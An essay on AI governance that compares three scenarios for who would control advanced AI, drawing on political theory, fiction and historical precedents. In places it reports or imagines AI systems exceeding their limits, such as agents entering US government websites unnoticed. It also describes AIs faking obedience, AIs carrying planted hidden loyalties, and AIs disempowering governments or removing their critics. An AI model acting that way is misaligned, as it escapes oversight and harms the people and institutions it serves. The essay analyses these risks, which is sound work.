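# Who Would Control Advanced AI? How to Judge the Scenarios of Developer Control, Open Spread and a Single Ruler

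## The three scenarios and what it means to control an AI

Control of advanced AI concerns who decides what the most capable systems do. It is a topic in AI governance, the study of how companies, states and the public should direct the development and use of AI. A few companies build the most capable systems today, and *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) put the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, within a few months of one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI fears that too few people could end up controlling AI, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, but would prefer joint governance to control by government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

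People who discuss the long-term future often assume one of three outcomes. Under Developer control, the companies that build AI, their leaders and their investors stay in charge. Under Open spread, highly capable AI reaches everyone and nobody can take it back. Under a Single ruler, one person or office ends up governing through AI.

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (chips and data centres) can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

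### Three claims that could be false

Nobody can judge a scenario of this kind without four particulars: who holds control, over which systems, against whose resistance, and for how long.

Developer control is the claim that sponsors keep the final say over the most capable systems indefinitely. They would face resistance from governments that want to direct those systems, rivals and thieves who want copies, customers, and the companies' own staff. The claim fails if a state takes over the leading models or rewrites their rules against the sponsors' will, or if models that the sponsors don't control catch up with the best and keep up. A leak of last year's model does not refute the claim, because it covers only the most capable systems.

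Open spread is the claim that highly capable AI reaches the general public and that no one can recall or contain it. Sponsors who would rather sell access than copies are an obstacle to this, and so are governments. The strength of the claim depends on what "highly capable" means. If it means as good as the best models of 2026, the claim is fairly modest, since those models will be ordinary in a few years. If it means as good as the best models of any given year, the claim is much stronger and contradicts Developer control. Either version would be false if a state could find and shut down most running copies, perhaps by controlling chips.

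In the Single ruler scenario, one person, or a group small enough to act as one, has unchecked power through AI. The domain needs stating here too, because ruling a country is very different from ruling the world. The resistance comes from courts, legislatures, soldiers, officials, the public and foreign states. If any of them could still remove the ruler or successfully refuse an order, the scenario does not apply.

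No event can confirm that sponsors will keep the final say "indefinitely", and a forecaster who names no date can never be proven wrong. It is more practical to ask whether sponsors will still have the final say in a specific year, such as 2035 or 2050.

Stated this way, the scenarios overlap. Sponsors could keep the newest systems while older but still dangerous ones circulate freely. Developer control could also gradually become single rule by a founder who still runs the same company. The list omits some possibilities, most obviously an elected government that holds the leading systems itself, or a settlement in which several bodies each hold a veto.

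### Few, many and one

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that supreme authority must lie with one person, a few or the many. The Single ruler scenario is rule by one, Developer control is rule by a few, and Open spread gives power to the many.

Aristotle also classified governments by whose interest the rulers serve. Rule by one, by a few and by many each has a true form, in which the rulers govern for the common interest, and a perverted form, in which they govern for their own. One ruler makes a kingship or a tyranny, and a few make an aristocracy or an oligarchy. Aristotle called rule by the many for everyone a constitution, and rule by the many for the poor alone a democracy, a word that then carried some contempt. Judging an AI scenario therefore requires asking whose interest the controllers serve and why they would go on serving it, as well as how many controllers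 there are.

Aristotle's aside about masters and slaves is more useful for answering that "why" than the sixfold table. He says a master rules for his own sake and looks after the slave only incidentally, because his mastery would end if the slave died. A company that treats its users well because it depends on their fees looks after them in roughly the same way, and the users do benefit, but only as long as the company depends on them.

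Aristotle's scheme fits the scenarios imperfectly in two ways. First, he conceded that wealth, rather than the number of rulers, is what really separates oligarchy from democracy, since the rich merely happen to be few. If everyone may download a model under Open spread but only the owners of data centres can run a million copies of it, the wealthy hold most of the power even though the many have the weights. Second, Open spread may not amount to rule at all. Aristotle imagined ten thousand people with nothing in common except trade and a promise not to harm one another, and denied that they formed a state. A world in which everyone has a powerful AI and nobody decides anything jointly looks much like that.

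Inoue's 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, applies Aristotle's six forms to AI but attaches them to a different trio. The "one" is a single dominant AI or the organisation that holds it, the "few" are competing states or companies, and the "many" are an ecosystem of interdependent AIs, people and firms. Because the AI systems do much of the ruling, whether the single dominant AI is a king or a tyrant depends on alignment, the technical work of making AI act as people intend. Inoue expects competition to push the few towards oligarchy and prefers the ecosystem, reasoning that AIs which depend on a network will look after it. Inoue asserts this more than demonstrates it. Where AI simply obeys, whether the ruler is a king or a tyrant depends instead on the motives and incentives of the human controllers.

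### Power, and where it comes from

The usual definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who called it the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out its will "despite resistance", on whatever basis (*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, 1922). By this definition, power comes in degrees and depends on what would happen in a conflict, so an executive who has always got their way because nobody objected may have a great deal of power or hardly any.

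Weber used a narrower term, *Herrschaft*, for the probability that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them but does not rule them. It would rule them if it could issue orders, supervise their execution and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. An AI company that dictates prices and terms to half an economy likewise has power without *Herrschaft*. Developer control requires only that kind of power, while the Single ruler scenario requires *Herrschaft*.

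Weber observed that a ruler normally needs a staff to command large numbers of people. The staff obey out of custom, affection, self-interest and, usually, a belief that the ruler is legitimate. An AI able to do the staff's work would reduce the ruler's need for them. That could allow an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of human supporters.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber's definition to AI and add a three-part test. Extreme concentration exists when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, when that actor uses it to severely disempower most people, and when nobody can contest or reverse the result. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. A company might acquire enormous power through AI and never use it against anyone, or a government might crush its opponents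 for ten years and then fall. Commentators who cite a company's market value as proof of coming tyranny have shown, at best, that the company has acquired power.

The sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources. Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* derives ideological power from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and economic power from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature produces. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* summarises the other two as military power, which is organised physical violence, and political power, which is the regulation of a territory and the special role of states. Mann separates military power from the state, unlike many theorists, partly because armies have so often overthrown the politicians who nominally commanded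 them.

Domhoff stresses that one kind of power can be turned into another, and the scenarios depend on such conversions. AI companies start with economic power. To keep control of their systems against a determined government, they would have to turn that power into political influence or into something that could deter soldiers, and a case for Developer control should explain how. A would-be Single ruler may start with a presidency, an army or a company, and the kinds of power they still need would depend on which. Mann thinks no single source of power can determine the shape of a society, which counts against any scenario that rests on money or drones alone.

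Mann also gives a reason to doubt Developer control. Modern science has hugely increased what people can do together, which Mann calls collective power. It has given scientists very little distributive power, the power of some people over others, because scientists put their work at the service of whoever holds the other sources of power. Mann's example is nuclear physics, where physicists made the discovery and the holders of economic, political and military power took charge of it. AI may differ, since its makers are rich corporations and the product can itself do work, but that claim needs an argument.

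### Six things people call control

In ordinary talk, "control of an AI" can mean at least six things. The owner of the weights may copy, alter, sell or delete the model. The owner of the compute can ration it or switch it off. Someone sets the model's rules, deciding in training and in the terms of service what it will refuse to do. Someone else gives it daily instructions. Legislators pass laws that govern it. Some actors can seize it, whether or not the law allows it.

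Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates three questions that people often confuse: how few organisations develop the leading models, how few provide AI services, and how few direct what the AI systems do. The answers vary independently. For example, three companies might develop every good model and license them to hundreds of hosts, or a couple of giant hosts might serve billions of people who each set their own tasks. Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated, that services were probably consolidating, and that control remained diffuse because so many users steer the systems day to day. Confusing the three questions leads to a good deal of fruitless argument, because one person can call AI highly concentrated, thinking of development, while another calls it highly decentralised, thinking of use, and both can be right.

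A reader of Barnett's post objected that the three form a chain, because whoever owns the hardware and software can cut everybody else off, and would probably do so during a rapid advance. On this view, users only have permission. Barnett replied that Amazon has final control over the servers it rents out, but it depends on customers' money and cannot use all that capacity itself, so it leaves renters free to run what they like. Contracts and law could strengthen the users' position, much as a depositor controls an account held on a bank's computers. Barnett then granted that appearances might be deceptive, and that governments had perhaps held real control all along, since they could always pass a law to nationalise AI.

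Weber's definition helps separate Barnett's measure of control in ordinary times from the objector's question of what happens when the host and the user want different things. Both are worth knowing, but Developer control depends on who has the "final say", which refers to cases of conflict. The users' freedom counts against Developer control only if it would survive a sponsor's serious attempt to end it. Revenue protects that freedom for as long as the sponsor needs the money.

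Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, is a good example for late 2026. Anthropic owns the weights and is itself owned by investors. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) covers the company's initial public offering and its ties to the technology giants. Control of compute is more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

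Little public law governs the model. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which President Trump also signed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or imposes penalties. Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. A legislature can still change the law, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for the most drastic change, nationalization. That is one columnist's opinion, but it shows that seizing the companies by statute has entered public debate.

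| Kind of control over Claude | Who holds it in late 2026 | Who could overrule the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the weights | Anthropic, on behalf of its investors | A court, or a state that takes over the company |
| Owning the compute | Chiefly cloud companies; behind them, Nvidia and TSMC | Governments with power over the sites, the electricity or the chip trade |
| Setting the model's rules | Anthropic | Lawmakers; perhaps a customer too important to lose |
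| Giving daily instructions | Subscribers, businesses and public agencies | Anthropic, by refusing, suspending or retraining |
| Making law over it | The United States first, then every state where Anthropic sells | Courts and voters |
| Being able to seize it | The US government openly; hackers or insiders by stealth | Courts, resisting staff, security teams |

No name appears in all six rows. Anthropic has full control of two and a veto over one more. Anthropic and the US Department of War have already fought over the rules, a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot for risks of this kind.

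Each scenario fills in the table differently. Under developer control, the sponsors stay in the rows for weights and rules, and governments never effectively use the means of control in the last two rows. Under open spread, anyone who wants the weights, the rules and the instructions can have them, but who owns the compute is left unspecified. Under a single ruler, one name appears in every row, or in enough rows that the others no longer matter.

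### The singleton and the three doctrines

Two older ways of classifying possible futures resemble these scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

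A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced. It may contain a huge variety of people pursuing different aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and this is Bostrom's main reason for thinking a good one desirable. The main danger is that a bad one would ruin the whole of civilisation, leaving no healthier society to flee to or imitate. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, but that trend is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole planet.

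A Single ruler would therefore head a singleton if they ruled the whole world, but not if they ruled one country among rivals. Developer control would produce a singleton only if one company, or a cartel acting as one, overcame every government. Open spread would tend to prevent a singleton unless everyone converged on the same values.

The second, more recent scheme comes from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts statements by researchers, executives and forecasters into three families. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive lead, large enough to overpower all rivals together, because AI that does AI research widens any gap. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. Under the replacement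 doctrine, AI takes over much or even nearly all human work, while states, markets and property continue in recognisable form.

These doctrines concern what AI will do to the world, while the three scenarios concern who directs it, so one doctrine can fit more than one scenario. Under the dominance doctrine somebody wins, but the winner could be a company, a state or a person, which makes it compatible with both Developer control and a Single ruler. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" inside a victorious country, since whoever controls the superintelligence could subvert the government it was supposed to serve. Open spread fits poorly with dominance, because if a first mover can disarm everyone, the copies in other hands are of little use. Under the replacement doctrine, all three scenarios become less extreme. Developer control then means very rich companies inside a working legal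 order, and the worry becomes that rulers who no longer need workers will stop caring about them.

The taxonomy has limits. The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for restraints on superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company, and their paper closes with a call for international coordination. They illustrate each doctrine with quotations but do not count how many experts hold it. They also admit that the doctrines overlap. Amodei appears under all three because he hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead into a durable one, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and describes a future of cures and growth within a familiar political order.

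### If the AI does not obey

According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine differs from the extinction doctrine only in its assumption that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to keep it under control. All three scenarios share that assumption. They differ in which humans give the orders, but in each one the machine carries them out.

Present systems satisfy it only roughly. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission some months earlier. According to Görgen, the company did not notice at the time. For a while, none of the parties in the table, whether they owned the weights, set the rules or gave the instructions, controlled the agents.

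How much the scenarios change depends on how the AI fails to obey. If a superintelligence pursues its own aims and nobody can stop it, who owns it no longer matters much. Cotra describes a version in which the disloyal AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. In a narrower failure, an AI obeys the wrong person because an engineer or an intruder has planted a hidden loyalty in it. The three scenarios still apply in that case, but the table would list the wrong controllers, and an apparent case of Developer control may be the early stage of single rule. People might also keep giving orders but gradually stop deciding anything important.

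The assumption is still worth making, because successful alignment would not remove the danger: a tyrant would want a superintelligence that obeys. Cotra argues that the situation would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, particularly during an intelligence explosion, the rapid speed-up in progress that occurs when AI does most AI research.

Once the claim is stated and the kind of control named, the first check is how much of a scenario's plausibility comes from novels and films, and how much support it gets from the history of earlier technologies and seizures of power. The second is feasibility, which covers whether developers can keep control, what follows if they lose it to everyone, and by what steps one person could gather it. The reader then asks whether the outcome would last, and finally whether it would be good to live under. Many people start with that last question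 and debate the merits of a world that could not arise or would not survive its first decade. A scenario is worth preventing if it passes the earlier checks but fails the last, and arrangements that deliberately divide the kinds of control in the table among different parties are the place to look for ways to prevent it.

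## What fiction contributes to the scenarios

Most people first encountered these three scenarios in novels or films, where a company, a crowd or a tyrant controls thinking machines. Familiar stories feel likely, so it helps to ask how much of each scenario's plausibility comes from fiction. A forecast that resembles a plot was not necessarily borrowed from it, but the plots still show which parts of each scenario storytellers worked out and which they skipped.

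### Companies that own the machines

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is an early picture of Developer control. The company Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers from synthetic organic matter in an island factory and sells them worldwide. Its managers hold the only copy of the formula and regard the robots as appliances. Ten years into the story, the world economy depends on robots, governments have armed them as soldiers, and human births are falling. Then Helena, the general manager's wife, burns the formula, the robots revolt, and the managers discover they have lost the one thing they could have traded for their lives. The robots spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

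Čapek's managers had less control than they thought even before the revolt. Busman, who handles the company's money, remarks during the siege that demand for robots had driven the business all along. Dr Gall, a scientist on the staff, had altered some of the robots at Helena's request without telling the other managers. The company owned the technology outright but lacked the final say over it, because customers decided what the robots did and its own staff changed how some of them were made.

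William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is set in a world of giant corporations. The Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family who take turns lying frozen in an orbiting villa, own two AIs called Wintermute and Neuromancer. The law limits how far AIs may develop, and an agency called the Turing Registry enforces the limit. Wintermute wants to merge with its twin, so it recruits a crew, including the hacker Case, to break into the villa and get a password from the only family member awake. When Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them. The merged AI ends up spanning the world's computer network, while the corporations carry on and Case goes back to hacking. In this plot a public agency restrains the AIs, and the owners lose them partly because hardly anyone in the family is conscious, although readers tend to remember a future in which private wealth outranks the state.

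In both Čapek's and Gibson's works, the owners lose to their own machines. That outcome is irrelevant if AI does what its controllers intend. It also takes the place of the contest on which Developer control depends, between a company with obedient AI and a government that wants to take it over. Neither work shows such a company holding out for decades.

### Dangerous tools in every hand

Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) comes closest to the Open spread scenario. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science, and SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* credits his 1993 paper with proposing the idea of the technological Singularity, the point beyond which machines or enhanced people surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. In the novel, set in San Diego in 2025, everyone has networked intelligence and covert communication, including high-school students, according to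 Stoddard's (2006) review. Three superpowers, China, the United States and an Indo-European Alliance, remain rivals but cooperate to stop new weapons from appearing.

Vinge describes how the danger spread. A couple of nations could destroy the world in the twentieth century, then dozens could, then regional hate groups could. By the time of the story, the means of mass death are "so cheap that cults and small criminal gangs could acquire it". Steelypips' *Vinge, Vernor* quotes this passage with some scepticism about the "happy miracles" by which, in Vinge's account, the world settled the grievances of its angriest groups just in time. The world has to survive that stage because the plot needs a populated San Diego in 2025, so its survival isn't evidence that a real world of widespread weapons would survive.

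The spread is also incomplete. The states in the novel rely on a Secure Hardware Environment, which reserves some bandwidth and a small part of every semiconductor for regulators (Boing Boing, 2006). It is built into new chips, which replace old ones as they become obsolete. Everyone has the tools, but the authorities can get into all of them, so Vinge's world falls short of Open spread. Stewart Brand's review, *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) in MIT Technology Review, describes a population that constantly fears someone will turn one of countless new tools into a weapon of annihilation.

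In the main plot, a mind-control technology is being secretly developed in a university laboratory. According to the readers' summaries in LibraryThing's *Rainbows End*, Alfred Vaz, the most senior intelligence officer investigating it, is secretly its mastermind and believes that enslaving humanity may be necessary to save it. Frightened of what the public can do, Vaz nearly replaces the existing order with single rule. The heroes foil his plot and the previous order returns, but he escapes. The idea that open spread could give a would-be ruler both a motive and a public excuse remains plausible without the rest of the story.

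### One ruler, human or machine

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), an old religious leader recalls that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people with machines enslave them. A holy war followed, and a ban on thinking machines still stands ten thousand years later. In prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, twenty conspirators use thinking machines to take over an empire and rule it for about a century, until they give a computer network too much autonomy and it enslaves them too.

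The second is Leto II, who has ruled for 3,500 years in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981). He controls the only remaining supply of the drug that space travel depends on, commands an army that obeys without question, has confiscated the great families' nuclear weapons, foresees the future and hardly ages. He keeps most subjects at a nearly medieval level of technology and seldom lets them travel. He intends his tyranny to end, and over many generations he has bred people whom no prophet can foresee. One of them, Siona, arranges his assassination. None of his advantages comes from a computer, so anyone who cites the book as a model of AI-backed tyranny needs to explain how AI would replace each of them.

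In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the ruler is a machine. An American president gives a computer command of the nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain where nobody can switch it off, believing that a deterrent is more credible if no human can waver. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. A secret attempt to disarm the warheads fails, and the novel ends with the machine in charge. In a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), people bring it down with help from Mars.

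Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) reaches a similar result without threats. Four great Machines plan the economy of a united world. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their plans and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who concludes that the Machines make the errors on purpose. Each error removes an opponent of the Machines from an influential post and harms almost nobody else. Officials keep their titles and go on giving instructions, while the Machines decide everything important. Nothing ends their rule, and Calvin does not want it to end. Whether anyone should welcome such a kind ruler is a question about values, which Asimov settles by stipulating that the Machines cannot harm humanity.

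Jones and Asimov identify two different sources of power, since Colossus can kill anyone who disobeys, while the Machines give advice that people would be worse off ignoring. Neither wrote about a human who rules through an obedient AI, as the Single ruler scenario requires, though Herbert did in a couple of sentences.

### What scholars have found in the stories

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a corresponding fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will satisfy their desires and fear that humans will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others and fear that the AI will turn against them. In each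 case, the degree of control determines whether the hope or the fear prevails.

The last pair is the one that bears on who controls AI. Cave and Dihal's scheme pairs having power over others with a machine uprising, although the natural counterpart is other people having power over you. If the scheme describes the stories correctly, someone who knows them well will have imagined the machines revolting many times and the machines' owners winning much less often.

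The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* found a similar preoccupation with control. The report grew out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts. An analysis presented to them, based on the subtitles of over 100,000 films, identified control, or its loss, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Popular portrayals in the English-speaking West also tend towards extremes of hope or gloom, and they usually give the machine a human body, partly because film and television are visual media. Exceptions include the planet-wide system in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the benevolent Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

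Fiction's preference for AI with bodies distorts the question of who would control it. A robot is in one place and belongs to one owner, and building an army of them takes a factory. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place and can run as many copies as the available compute allows. Scenes of robots storming a building are therefore a poor guide to whether a company can keep its models to itself.

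Storytellers also avoid some futures because they are hard to write. Vinge acknowledged in a 2012 lecture that if the most important characters are superhumanly intelligent, ordinary humans can no longer understand much of what happens. Novelists have good reason to keep superintelligence in the background or limit its abilities, so that a hacker or a schoolgirl can still change the outcome. Fiction therefore probably overstates how much individuals could do against whoever holds the best systems.

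Fiction can also affect the world it describes. Brand's MIT Technology Review piece credits Gibson's "cyberspace" with inspiring early internet enthusiasts, and Neal Stephenson's fictional "Metaverse" with helping to bring about virtual worlds such as Second Life. A technology may therefore resemble an old novel because its engineers read it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives of AI risk also shape government agendas, funding and regulation by fixing in advance which futures officials consider. The influence is fairly easy to believe in Brand's examples, which are products and their names, but it is harder to show that a novel changed who holds power.

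### Why a plot is poor evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued against treating fiction as evidence in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Historical cases at least happened, whereas an author invents fictional ones under rules of drama that have no connection with what is likely. A story also has to settle on a definite outcome, so an author cannot write that the company keeps control with 60 per cent probability and loses it otherwise. Readers who know that the story is invented may still take it as their starting point, ask how reality will differ from *The Terminator*, and adjust too little. They then never consider the futures that resemble no film, which make up most of the possibilities.

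Bostrom described the selection effect in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it the "good-story bias". Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or heroic resistance, because audiences wouldn't enjoy it. If people judge what is realistic by what they watch and read, they will overrate futures that make good stories and underrate dull ones. Among the scenarios here, they would give too much weight to a tyrant or a rebellion, and too little to a future in which regulators, companies and procurement offices argue for decades over who may change a model's rules.

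Detail causes a further error, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture, and so more convincing, while making it less likely. Suppose a story about a Single ruler needs five things to happen: one company pulls ahead, its lead lasts, its chief executive gives the AI a secret loyalty, nobody on the staff finds out, and the army stands aside. If each step has a generous 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A sixth step with the same chance lowers that to about 12 per cent.

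Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because it includes the same break in relations and adds an invasion. Yet the group asked about Poland gave a typical estimate of 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent from the other group.

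Multiplying the chances of each step gives the probability of one story, but many stories may lead to the same outcome, so showing that a novel's plot is improbable does little to show that its ending is. If six mutually exclusive routes lead to one-person rule and each has a 5 per cent chance, the outcome has a 30 per cent chance. Sceptics can also misuse the arithmetic by splitting one step into ten and treating each part as an independent obstacle, when success at the first would nearly guarantee the rest.

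### What invented scenarios are good for

Defenders of scenario writing can accept all of this and reply that they never presented their scenarios as a sample of the future. The writer of a scenario has to say what happens next, which often exposes a gap that a general statement hides. Scenarios can also test a plan. If a company intends to keep control by guarding a secret, readers of *R.U.R.* might ask what happens when a trusted insider destroys or alters it. If governments intend to police every chip, readers of *Rainbows End* might ask who would notice if the chief investigator were the culprit. These are sensible questions even if the plots are unlikely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) puts fiction to a similar practical use, drawing on 824 films, television series, novels and science books to improve how robots behave.

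The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) shows how a set of scenarios can counter the influence of any single one. Tegmark lists twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI and gives no odds. In some, a superintelligence governs as a benevolent dictator, a hidden protector or a zookeeper that keeps a few humans around. In others, people, cyborgs and machines live side by side under strong property rights, or a surveillance state prevents anyone from building superintelligence. Humans die out in several. Only one of the twelve, which Tegmark calls the "enslaved god", combines a superintelligence with humans fully in control of it, and the result there depends on who those humans are. Developer control and the Single ruler, in their superintelligent versions, both fit inside that one entry, so assuming that AI will be obedient leaves out much of the list.

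Tegmark also opens the book with a short story about Developer control. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it obedient. The team first earns money by having the AI do online piecework, then moves into films, technology companies and news channels. Finally, it uses its media and wealth to shift politics until it effectively runs the world. A case for Developer control has to explain how money leads to persuasion and persuasion to political power, and the story covers both steps. It is much weaker on how others would resist, since the world's governments fail to notice what is going on.

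*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is the best-known recent attempt to write a scenario as a forecast. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI takes over the work of AI research. Chinese spies steal the weights of one model, and the US government becomes steadily more involved. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead with an AI that only pretends to obey and eventually kills off humanity. In the other, researchers slow down and produce AI that does obey, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up directing a superintelligence. The second ending is more relevant to the question of who controls AI because, although it is happier, it still leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power.

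Unlike a novel, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred people. Its team also published separate forecasts of compute, security and the pace of research, so critics could challenge the assumptions directly. Within about three months, a critic who writes under the name titotal found faults in the model behind the dates, and the team made corrections. Readers cannot correct a novel such as *Neuromancer* in this way. But *AI 2027* is still a long sequence of specific events, and the vividness that won it so many readers also makes the whole sequence seem more likely than it is. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the main breakthrough was a year later than the one in the story.

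A reader can therefore take a mechanism from a story if it still makes sense without the characters and the ending. One such mechanism, from *Colossus*, is that a state that gives a machine sole command of its missiles and removes the off switch may be unable to reverse the decision. Whether any state would do so is a separate question, and the story is not evidence that one would. Nor can a reader learn from a story how likely an event is, when it would happen, or whether an arrangement that lasts until the final page is stable. Someone who finds a scenario convincing can test it by writing the dullest version, with competent opponents and no chosen hero, and checking which steps are still plausible. They can then look for real cases in which something similar to those steps happened.

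## What the historical precedents show

Real cases have an advantage over novels because the people in them met resistance that no author had invented. But there are few such cases, and writers tend to pick the ones that suit their forecast. A precedent is most useful for showing what the arrangement depended on, because readers can then ask whether AI would change it.

### A company that ruled India

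The usual precedent for Developer control is the East India Company. It began in 1600 as a joint-stock trading company with a royal charter, and the World History Encyclopedia calls it the largest and most successful private enterprise ever created. For a century and a half it mainly traded from posts on the Indian coast. Then its troops won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, which gave it control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. The company could now tax millions of people. Its army eventually grew to more than 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of Britain's own forces, according to a Common Dreams summary of an August 2026 New York Times essay by the historian William Dalrymple.

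The Company needed many people's help to get that far. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and a Lowy Institute review of Dalrymple's history of the Company says that Bengali bankers paid it more than £4 million to unseat the ruler of Bengal. The same review says that Hyderabad, the Marathas and Tipu Sultan could have defeated it completely around 1780 if their alliance had held. The Company also had a formidable lobby in Parliament, even by the lower of two estimates. Dalrymple says that about 40 per cent of members owned its stock, while The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) says that nearly a quarter of the Commons in the 1770s owned its stock or were paid by it. The figures may describe different years.

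It did not save the Company. After a financial crisis in 1772, Parliament lent it money on condition that it recognised the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territory. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, whose six government appointees monitored and directed the Company's policies. After that, Parliament renewed the charter for only twenty years at a time and removed privileges at each renewal, as UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* describes. The Company lost its last trading monopoly, on tea from China, in 1833. It kept conquering territory throughout this period, and by 1856 it ruled India up to the Himalayas, directly or through allies. In 1857 its Indian soldiers rebelled after a rumour that their rifle cartridges were greased with the fat of forbidden or sacred animals. The rest of its army put the revolt down brutally, and in 1858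 the Crown took over its territory and troops.

Dalrymple rightly concludes that "states can master corporations", even corporations with armies, but it took 85 years from the British government's first loan to the East India Company until the government took over its rule in India. Parliament was able to intervene only because the Company was short of cash. By 1784 a government board could overrule the Company, which still gave the daily orders in India until the takeover.

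AI could change both conditions. A company whose systems earned enough to pay for their own expansion would not need such a loan, although the AI companies of 2026 rely heavily on outside investors. The army matters more. The Company's troops could mutiny, and their British officers were subjects of the Crown who were unlikely to fight it for a board of directors. When the transfer came, the main protest came from European soldiers who wanted a new enlistment bounty. An army of obedient machines would not mutiny or hesitate over which side to serve. No AI company has such an army, and a state would presumably notice one being built.

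### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This case is relevant to how long anyone can keep a powerful technology to themselves. We can't use it to judge whether a company could resist a state, because the American bomb was a government project.

Secrecy, scarce uranium and the need for enormous factories protected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. President Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" develop a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that they soon would (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). Spies such as Klaus Fuchs shortened the Soviet project. The bombing of Hiroshima had in any case revealed that a bomb would work, which was the most valuable secret.

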